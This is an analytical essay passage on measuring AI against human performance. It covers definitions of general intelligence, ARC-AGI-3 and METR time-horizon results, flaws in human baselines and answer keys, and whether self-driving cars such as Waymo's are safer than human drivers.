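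Nobody can calculate the real sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no program can work out *K* for every environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one would have to check what every shorter program does. Some of them run forever without giving an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which. *K* also depends on the programming language used. Legg and Joel Veness later estimated the measure by testing agents on randomly generated programs, but such estimates depend on the language and sample chosen.

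Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learning method beats another when performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. Legg and Hutter weight environments unequally, so the theorem does not apply to their sum. The more serious objection is that no system with finite resources could do well across all computable environments. But the formula could still rank systems that do badly in most of them.

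Removing people from the definition can also change how current machines are rated. Yampolskiy suggested in 2020 that, under Legg's definition, AI was already smarter than any individual person, because one system could in principle combine the skills of many separate programs. He called this claim somewhat controversial. He did not calculate any scores, and nobody had built the combined system.

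### Chollet's measure of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. He argued that skill alone does not show intelligence, because developers can increase it by adding training data. Suppose two programs each win 80% of their games at a new board game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. They are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently.

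Besides practice, the comparison has to account for the range of tasks, what the system knew at the start (its priors), and how far the test tasks differ from those it has practised. If the first program's developers had written good strategy into it, its fast learning would be less impressive.

Chollet wanted people and machines to start from similar priors, so he based the original ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids, on what children know very early about objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. This overlaps with the core knowledge that Lake and colleagues thought machines were missing. His measure is therefore still tied to people, and he calls it "general" only in a limited sense. People cannot handle problems in four or more dimensions, for example. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple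 rule that always goes to the farthest point next. A mind with different priors might solve those problems easily but struggle with Chollet's puzzles.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores mean

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small interactive games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. A player has to work out the goal by trying actions and seeing what changes, and then reach it. The score takes account of how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that finishes a game by trial and error can still score low. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as isolating abstract reasoning and making the same demands as real tasks: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation.

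People can solve every game in the test, though any one person may not solve them all. Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that the leading models all scored below 1% at launch. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, put the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50% in its revised paper. The foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, and on 3 September it gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

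The difference came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. ARC Prize used its standard harness for the lower score and treats that score as the fair comparison with other models. The other harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it at each step.

The 0.50% score was strong evidence that models with expert knowledge of many subjects could not yet learn unfamiliar games as people do, which is a large gap in general intelligence by human standards. The 62.7% score shows that the gap narrowed greatly within six months but did not close under the standard conditions. The 99.9% score suggests that much of the remaining gap came from difficulty keeping track of information, which extra software could fix.

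Which September score matters more depends on the question. A researcher comparing models needs them all to use the same harness, while a customer wants to know what the complete system can do. Burnell and colleagues' preference for testing whole systems would also favour the higher score, provided the software is part of the product. People are likewise tested with their built-in memory intact.

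Under Chollet's definition, neither score is enough to determine how intelligent the system is. Knowledge that developers build into a harness counts as a prior, and training on similar games counts as experience. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but developers can still train it on other games of the same type. OpenAI describes the test as saturated, while ARC Prize has not claimed that Astra is AGI. Both positions are reasonable, because a system can learn these games as well as people do and still fail at other things people can do.

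### The claim in *Nature*

In February 2026, a month before ARC-AGI-3 appeared, Chen and colleagues claimed in *Nature* that AI has human-level intelligence. They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for breadth across subjects and strong performance within each. As Erika Johnson explains in an article for their university, they do not require perfection, mastery of every subject, human-like mechanisms or superhuman ability, since no individual person is perfect or masters everything.

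They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation good enough to pass a Turing test. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They say leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They think we should judge machines by their words and actions, since we judge people that way without looking inside their heads.

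They also answer objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes or discusses. They dispute the view that intelligence requires a body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They dispute the view that it requires goals of one's own by comparing a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when asked. Some object that models need far more data than children, and they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one.

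In the chess example, they disagree directly with Chollet, who considers the faster learner more intelligent. Their position is reasonable if the question is what a system can do now. But people can learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, so this ability belongs among the cognitive tasks in the paper's own definition. The first ARC-AGI-3 results showed that the models of early 2026 were very poor at one form of this kind of learning. A single gap is compatible with "almost all", but this one affects every task that is new to a system.

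In the comments on Daily Nous, philosophers raised other problems. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then call it a human-centred bias to require a body, although some human cognitive tasks involve movement. Tim Maudlin argued that it isn't bias to consider where behaviour comes from. A shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been making convincing imitation fruit. This argument is a good reason to test models on questions they cannot have seen in training, but it does not show that they would fail.

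Alfredo Vannacci makes a different objection in *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter to *Nature*. He argues that intelligence is the only explanation we have for people's cognitive behaviour, whereas the statistical prediction of tokens is already enough to explain the behaviour of language models. He would accept that a system had general intelligence only if its behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain. This standard is too strict, because a complete account of the neurons behind human thought would then show that people are not intelligent either. Token prediction is also an incomplete explanation, because it leaves out, for example, how a model adds two numbers.

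In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus take the original meaning of AGI to be flexible competence under new conditions, and they accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening it. This simplifies the history, since Gubrud's description compared machines with the human brain. Their evidence on reliability is more convincing. When people and language models rated news sources under identical conditions, they often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers.

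They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This forecast is weak evidence about intelligence, because AI's effect on productivity also depends on costs, laws and how quickly firms change. Their claim that systems remain unreliable in new situations became harder to defend after Astra's results in September, at least for games.

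More results may not settle the argument, because the participants are measuring different things. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. He assessed it under several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on psychological testing or learning efficiency did not, and economic definitions required evidence about how far AI had replaced workers. He did all the scoring himself, so others still need to check it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* article, objects mainly to the article's question. It argues that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, and that a system can have some without the others.

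## How human performance is measured for comparison

To decide whether a system has reached human level, researchers need a human score to compare with the system's. They choose who takes the test, under what conditions, and which statistic represents the group. Any of these choices can determine whether the system or the people score higher.

### Who takes the test, and how

*An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) compares language models with 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China, who had studied psychiatry but had not yet qualified as doctors. Six students answered each of the 1,737 questions, so each student answered about 35. The human baseline is the average share of correct answers. Because it is based on more than 10,000 answers, it is a fairly precise estimate of how such students perform, but a model that beats it hasn't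 necessarily matched practising psychiatrists.

Time limits also affect human scores. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses results from a reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large health study of British adults. Participants had two minutes to answer 13 questions, or about nine seconds each. A low score could reflect slow reading as much as weak reasoning, while a language model can read all 13 questions almost instantly. Without the limit, the same people would probably score higher.

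Pay affects how hard people try, since a bonus for correct answers rewards care, while a flat hourly rate gives little financial reason to struggle with a difficult question. Instructions and tools can favour either people or machines, as when people received practice on nested sentences and language models did not. Burnell and colleagues would give both the same instructions and tools, but a two-minute limit would still not be equally demanding for a person and a computer.

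The comparison also depends on which statistic is used. Suppose five people score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 95 on a test, and an AI system scores 75. The system beats the average of 63 and four of the five people, but not the best one. Researchers can also count a question as solved if anyone in the group solved it. Two people who each solve a different half of the questions then have a joint score of 100%, though each scored 50% alone. The claim that people can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3 is based on a joint score. An employer deciding whether a system could do a typical employee's work needs the average, while someone claiming that AI exceeds all human ability has to compare it with the best people available.

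### Faults in published baselines

Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025). Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, list three common faults: samples that are small or made up of whoever was easiest to recruit, different questions for the people and the models, and no statement of uncertainty. Wei and colleagues recommend more rigorous methods for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines. They turned these recommendations into a checklist, which they used for the review and other researchers can follow when collecting their own baselines.

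Each of these faults can reverse a result. If 20 people average 80% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average of the wider group they came from runs from about 73% to 87%. A model that scores 85% has beaten the average of those 20 people but may not beat the average of the wider group. If the people answered only 50 of the 1,000 questions given to the model, those 50 might also have been unusually easy or hard.

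*HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well models predict the reasoning of particular people, has a very small human baseline of 13 participants, who retook the test after 14 days. Their score measures how consistently people repeat their own answers, which is a different task from predicting someone else's. The researchers acknowledge this and calculate the uncertainty. On predicting how people change their beliefs, the best model's upper bound (72.7) was below the human lower bound (80.9), so the difference is clear. On inferring people's current beliefs, the ranges overlapped, and the researchers did not claim a difference.

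Readers can easily detect some of these problems if developers publish enough information. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and justify the comparison they used instead. These details let readers see how much a claim of human-level performance depends on a weak baseline.

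### When people disagree with the answer key

Even a well-chosen group can get a misleading score if the answer key is wrong. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) tested for this problem in nine well-known benchmarks on subjects such as humour, morality and other people's beliefs. The researchers recruited 117 people online, paid them 15 dollars an hour, and showed them a random sample of 30 questions from each benchmark. Participants rated each possible answer on a slider from 0 to 100, then rated how confident they were.

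The researchers converted the ratings into choices to compare them with the answer keys. For a yes-or-no question, the choice depended on whether the rating was above or below 50. For most questions with several answers, they took the answer with the highest rating. Across the nine benchmarks, people agreed with the key 69.7% of the time on average.

| Benchmark task | Agreement with the key | Responses per question |
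|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% | 10 |
| Beliefs and actions of other people (BigToM) | 82% | 9.5 |
| Irony | 73% | 9 |
| Reasoning about fantasy worlds | 73% | 7 |
| Dark humour | 73% | 22 |
| Moral permissibility | 72% | 11 |
| Everyday social situations | 68% | 6 |
| Ambiguous stories | 53% | 4 |
| Supportive or unsupportive language | 45% | 11 |

Some of the disagreement clearly comes from the answer key. One question asks why Jan searched a house, having said that she was scared there might be a robber. The key accepts only "was afraid of criminals", but most participants also thought "be safe" and "secure" were very likely answers. The key marks another item, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average rating of 69.4, where 100 meant definitely supportive. A model that agrees with the key on such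 questions gains points even though its answers differ from most people's.

By Ying and colleagues' own rule of dividing 100% by the number of options, chance for supportive language would be 33%, because they sorted those ratings into three categories. They put it at 50% and describe the 45% result as below chance. Four responses per question are too few to show how a population would answer an ambiguous story. Rating every option on a slider is a different task from choosing one, so people would not necessarily score 69.7% on the original tests. The individual examples are stronger evidence of bad answer keys than the average is.

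People also disagreed with one another, and not just because they were unsure. On some questions about irony and fantasy worlds, two highly confident groups gave ratings at opposite ends of the scale. In other cases, people confidently gave ratings near the middle because they thought a statement was only moderately supportive. An answer key with a single answer per question doesn't record these divisions or moderate judgments.

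Treating the majority's answer as correct can make a machine look superhuman. Suppose 60% of people find each of several remarks ironic. The average person will agree with the majority 60% of the time, but a model that always gives the majority answer will score 100%. The model doesn't understand irony better than people do, and it is a poor copy of them as a group because it never gives the answer that the other 40% would.

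Ying and colleagues make five recommendations for tests of whether a system is human-like:

- Take the correct labels from people's actual responses, using samples large enough to repeat the result.
- Compare the model with the whole distribution of human answers.
- Record how strongly each person holds a judgement and how sure they are of it.
- Start from a theory of the ability being tested.
- Use richer tasks that resemble real situations.

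The fourth recommendation responds to the heavy use of the Sally-Anne test to measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. To pass, a child has to realise that someone who didn't see an object being moved will look for it in its old place. A review published in 2020 found 220 tasks and measures for theory of mind in children, so the Sally-Anne test covers very little of the ability. It is also famous enough to be in the training data of language models.

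Ying and colleagues limit their recommendations to human-like systems, because copying human errors would be pointless in, for instance, a program that proves theorems. But faulty answer keys also affect claims about human-level performance. If the key is wrong on 10% of questions, a person who answers everything correctly scores 90%, and a model that has learned the key writer's habits can score higher.

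### A scale based on everyone alive

Romero and colleagues address a different problem, which is that scores from different tests and different groups of people are not comparable. They want to express difficulty as the share of the world's population that would succeed. If *p* is that share, the level *L* of a question is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

*B* is the base of the scale, and each level up divides the share of people who succeed by *B*. With a base of 10, questions that 10% to 100% of people can answer lie between levels 0 and 1, and those that 1% to 10% can answer lie between levels 1 and 2.

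If 3% of the world's people would solve a certain problem, its level is −log₁₀(0.03), or about 1.5. If researchers test only university students and 30% of them succeed, the same formula gives −log₁₀(0.3), or about 0.5. The problem seems one level easier only because the students are ten times as likely to solve it. Using the students' figure, a system that could solve problems only up to level 1 would appear able to solve this one.

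Nobody has given such tests to a representative sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues ask language models to estimate *p*. They give a model the question, the share of a known group that answered it correctly and a description of that group. For example, 19% of students correctly answered a question about calculating walking speed in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The model has to estimate what share of all living people would answer correctly, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, health and forgetting.

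The researchers checked this kind of estimate where they already knew the answer. They gave the models results from a subset of a test's participants, such as men or the students of one country, and asked for the success rate of all participants. The table compares five language models with the simplest alternative, using the smaller group's result unadjusted. ICAR is a set of reasoning tests taken mostly by young adults online, and TIMSS is an international test of school mathematics and science. Errors are in percentage points, and a correlation of 1 would mean the estimates rose and fell exactly in line with the true rates.

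| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, language models | 3.0 to 4.3 | 12.1 to 16.4 |
| Average error, no adjustment | 6.8 | 12.9 |
| Correlation, language models | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation, no adjustment | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the models reduced the error considerably. On TIMSS, all five models had a lower correlation than no adjustment, and only two had a smaller average error, by less than one point. Romero and colleagues expect better models and training data to close the gap, but these results give little reason to use the adjustment for tests as varied as TIMSS.

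Small errors in the estimated share also change the level more for hard questions, because the scale is logarithmic. If the true share is 3%, an estimate of 6% lowers the level from 1.5 to 1.2, and an estimate of 0.3% raises it to 2.5. Both estimates are within three percentage points of the true share, which is about the best model's average error on ICAR. The method is therefore least reliable for the hardest questions, which matter for claims about superhuman ability.

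The most serious objection is that the check doesn't test the estimate that the scale depends on. The check extrapolates from some participants in a test to all participants in the same test, which is much easier than extrapolating from students to everyone alive, including people who have never been to school. Success also varied greatly by country. The correlation was about 0.59 in one group of countries, which included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02, or practically zero, in another, which included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that this shows the method gets predictably worse as cultural distance grows. That may help to diagnose the error, but a worldwide scale has to work in both groups of countries.

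Using a language model to set the scale for other language models also raises a limited concern about circularity. The model estimates how hard each question is for people and doesn't mark the tested system's answers, but errors in its estimates can still place a system too high or too low relative to people.

A single base of 10 did not suit every ability. The researchers had a language model rate how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, then compared those ratings with the estimated success rates. For attention, the best base was about 17, so each higher level cut the share of people who succeed to about a seventeenth. For spatial reasoning, it was about 1.3, so each higher level made little difference. Level 3 in one ability is therefore not comparable with level 3 in another until someone recalibrates the scales.

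The whole world's population is also an undemanding standard, since it includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this, but they use the population to set the scale, not as a target. As with the metre, the choice of unit matters less than using it consistently. Once the scale is set, researchers can use it to compare students, surgeons and AI systems.

### Task length as a human unit

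Researchers can also measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. The best-known version of this approach comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes about half the time. This is more intuitive than a percentage on a benchmark, and researchers can keep using the unit as models improve, provided they can find longer tasks.

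METR first pays people to attempt each task and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model several times and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%. For a made-up model with a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1, the probability is 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. The same model's 80% horizon is therefore only 30 minutes, so the required reliability has to accompany any statement about a horizon.

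METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its human times on professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Failed attempts don't affect the time, so a task most people fail can count as short if the few who succeed are quick.

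Like a new employee or freelancer, the testers don't know the project beforehand, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need in their normal job. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI is usually several times faster. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an AI with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of the tasks are about software, and METR has found very different horizons in other fields.

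### Why the unit is under strain

Human completion times are hard to measure for long tasks. Five attempts at a 40-hour task could take 200 hours of skilled work, and some of the five people might fail. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times, one fewer than before, and the other 26 had estimates. The human times were therefore least certain at the task lengths where the newest models were being tested.

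Changing the tasks also changed the horizons measured for the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The estimated doubling time for horizons, based on models since 2023, fell from 165 to 131 days. Most of the new values were within the old ranges of uncertainty, but those ranges were very wide. According to a March note by METR (2026), the collection's roughly 230 tasks belong to only about 80 families of similar tasks, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

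By then, the strongest models could do most of the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had too few tasks that the model usually failed, which it needs to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

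In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to the testers as well as the tasks. He describes the testers as a very small and biased sample of METR's peers and says the benchmark shows almost nothing about real progress. That conclusion is too strong, because if the testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if the bias changed with task length. That could well happen, because METR measured completion times for most of the short tasks but estimated them for most of the long ones.

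There is evidence that the time humans take on a task doesn't convert evenly into difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming an even conversion. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A model improving at a constant rate would appear to improve quickly through the first range and then slow down.

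METR has also tried money as a unit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The first test used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, costing roughly $2,500. It based the estimate on interviews with two contributors and a language model's guesses about the effort behind each improvement. METR calls the estimate very uncertain and, as with the long tasks, few people have recorded how long the work took.

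*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements and reported that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Time is a less suitable unit for such work because two people can each spend ten hours on an evaluation and produce results of very different quality.

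Results from inside AI companies raise a similar doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. This counts against extending METR's trend to ordinary work, where tasks are less clearly defined, but it does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

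## Whether "no worse than a human" is safe enough

Human performance can also serve as a safety target. A company that wants a machine to drive, advise patients or watch a laboratory for hazards can argue that the machine only has to be as safe as the people who do the job now:

1. Society already accepts the risk that people pose when they do the task.
2. Researchers can measure the machine's risk on the same terms.
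3. If the machine and the people have the same average risk, they will do the same amount of harm.
4. A machine that matches people is therefore safe enough.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't demand perfection, a standard that would exclude machines far safer than the people they would replace. Regulators and companies have developed it most fully for driving, where governments have counted human failures for decades.

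### Which driver sets the standard

Traffic crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025. People keep driving despite these deaths, but they don't accept everything that contributes to them. Drink-driving is a crime, yet the crashes it causes count toward the average driver's record.

Suppose that drunk, tired or distracted people drive 10% of all miles and crash five times per million miles, while everyone else crashes once. The average is 1.4 crashes per million miles. A sober, alert driver who switched to a car that only matched this average would crash 40% more often.

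Regulators therefore compare machines with a "competent and careful" driver. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and its accompanying guidance gives figures for this driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h the car travels about 19 metres in that time. The system is meant to avoid any crash that this driver could have avoided.

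In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two much broader successors, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They cover systems ranging from those that may ask a person to take over to those that never need one, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' summary, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it can't rely on software that changes itself by learning on the road. Manufacturers must also provide evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads, and keep reporting on performance afterwards, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

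The draft of January 2026 required systems to match a good driver and also to be free from unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A car could equal a careful driver on average and still fail the second condition, for example if it never recognised one unusual kind of barrier.

The new rules leave more room for argument about what counts as a careful driver. In May 2026 the UK proposed explanatory text asking each manufacturer to explain how it applies the standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). One company might compare its system with a model driver, as the 2020 guidance did, while another might describe how a good driver behaves and show that its car does the same. The proposal also allows for national differences. This flexibility is reasonable, but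 two companies could meet the same wording with quite different levels of safety.

### How many miles would show parity

Deaths matter most when comparing safety, but they are also the hardest outcome to compare because they are so rare per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers.

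Suppose human drivers have a death rate of *r* per mile. A fleet with the same rate would have a chance of (1 − *r*)^*n* of driving *n* miles without a death, and for a very small *r* this is almost exactly *e*^(−*rn*). If the fleet does drive that far without a death, either it was lucky or its true rate is lower than *r*. To have 95% confidence that its rate is lower, the chance of such luck must be no more than 5%. Setting *e*^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives

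*n* = −ln(0.05)/*r*

Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the fleet has to drive about three times the average distance people drive per death. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, this is about 275 million miles. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a commentary also from RAND, points out that a hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. At the 2024 rate of 1.19, given in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, the distance falls to about 252 million miles.

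Even a single death would raise the required mileage. The chance of no more than one death, (1 + *rn*)*e*^(−*rn*), would then have to be 5% or less, which takes about 435 million miles at the original rate.

Proving that a fleet is somewhat better than people takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that proving a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 44. Chance alone typically moves a count of 44 up or down by six or seven, so the gap is only just large enough to be convincing. The paper objects that RAND and others used a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That criticism is fair when a fleet has had two or three deaths, but the choice of distribution makes little difference at 44.

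Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot show that a car is safe before people can buy it. Regulators must either rely on other evidence, such as simulations, or allow cars onto the road before the proof is complete. Companies also keep changing their software, and miles driven by an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the two drive alike. The UN's restriction on self-modifying software helps because it stops the system from drifting away from the version the manufacturer tested.

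### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. This doesn't settle the question of deaths, because the formula for a fleet with no deaths doesn't apply. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Waymo wasn't to blame, but its comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

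Injuries are common enough to compare. The company's figures, in crashes per million miles, are:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The top row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. The human figures come from police records in the same areas, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For the middle row, Waymo raised the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It didn't make this correction for the other rows, which probably makes its advantage look smaller there.

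The reductions also vary plausibly by type of crash. Waymo cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but 88 rear-end crashes, compared with an expected 169. A cautious driver can avoid most collisions at intersections but has less control over the car behind.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, checked the claim independently. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse than people.

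These results rest partly on judgement. Companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the IIHS researchers read each report and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 22% of 736 crashes across several companies, including 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars. If the right number for Waymo was twice as high, the overall reduction compared with human drivers would have fallen to about 37%.

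Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, raises two other doubts about the IIHS comparison. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes, and slower crashes do less damage. But Waymo's cars also kept off highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile, which makes the comparison harder on Waymo. The second doubt is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. If sober and attentive drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% below theirs.

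Nobody can directly check whether a self-driving car meets a "competent and careful" standard, because nobody records how many miles people drive while alert. Waymo instead compares its system with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. In 2022 it reported that the model avoided 62.5% of a small set of simulated fatal crashes and that its own system avoided 75%. This is the right kind of comparison for that standard, but Waymo built both the model and the system, and a simulation can leave out whatever its designers didn't think of.

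Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo will need about a billion miles to know how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. Human drivers would have around three deaths in the distance Waymo has covered and around 12 in a billion miles, so he is right that the present numbers are too small for a comparison. He also notes that most of the data come from places with good driving conditions. Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio after floodwater swept one of its cars away.

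Changing the human comparison group can reverse the result. Impact NYC, an organization, claimed that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire vehicles but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter about transport, says this claim is wrong. Professional drivers are a reasonable comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo has had only about three serious crashes in 271 million miles, so another fleet could hardly have a significantly lower rate. The two sides probably disagree because they counted different crashes.

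The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* criticises sceptics for treating every gap in the data as a reason to claim we know nothing. That criticism is justified for injuries in the cities and weather where Waymo operates, because its injury rates are much lower than human drivers' on nearly every measure. The evidence does not cover deaths, snow or other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors don't disclose their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

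### How much safer the public wants machines to be

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known case for accepting a small improvement over human drivers. They modelled the effects of allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all the futures they considered, and in some the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

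Most of the benefit of starting early has to come from the cars getting better sooner or spreading faster, as a simplified example shows. Suppose 40,000 people die on the roads each year and cars that are 10% safer take over a tenth of all driving. They save 400 lives a year, or 4,000 in ten years. A society that waited ten years for cars that are 90% safer would save 3,600 lives a year once those cars took over the same share of driving. If the early cars never improved, that society would make up the difference in little more than a year. Kalra and Groves expected cars to improve sooner and spread faster with an early start, partly because they would improve with experience on the road.

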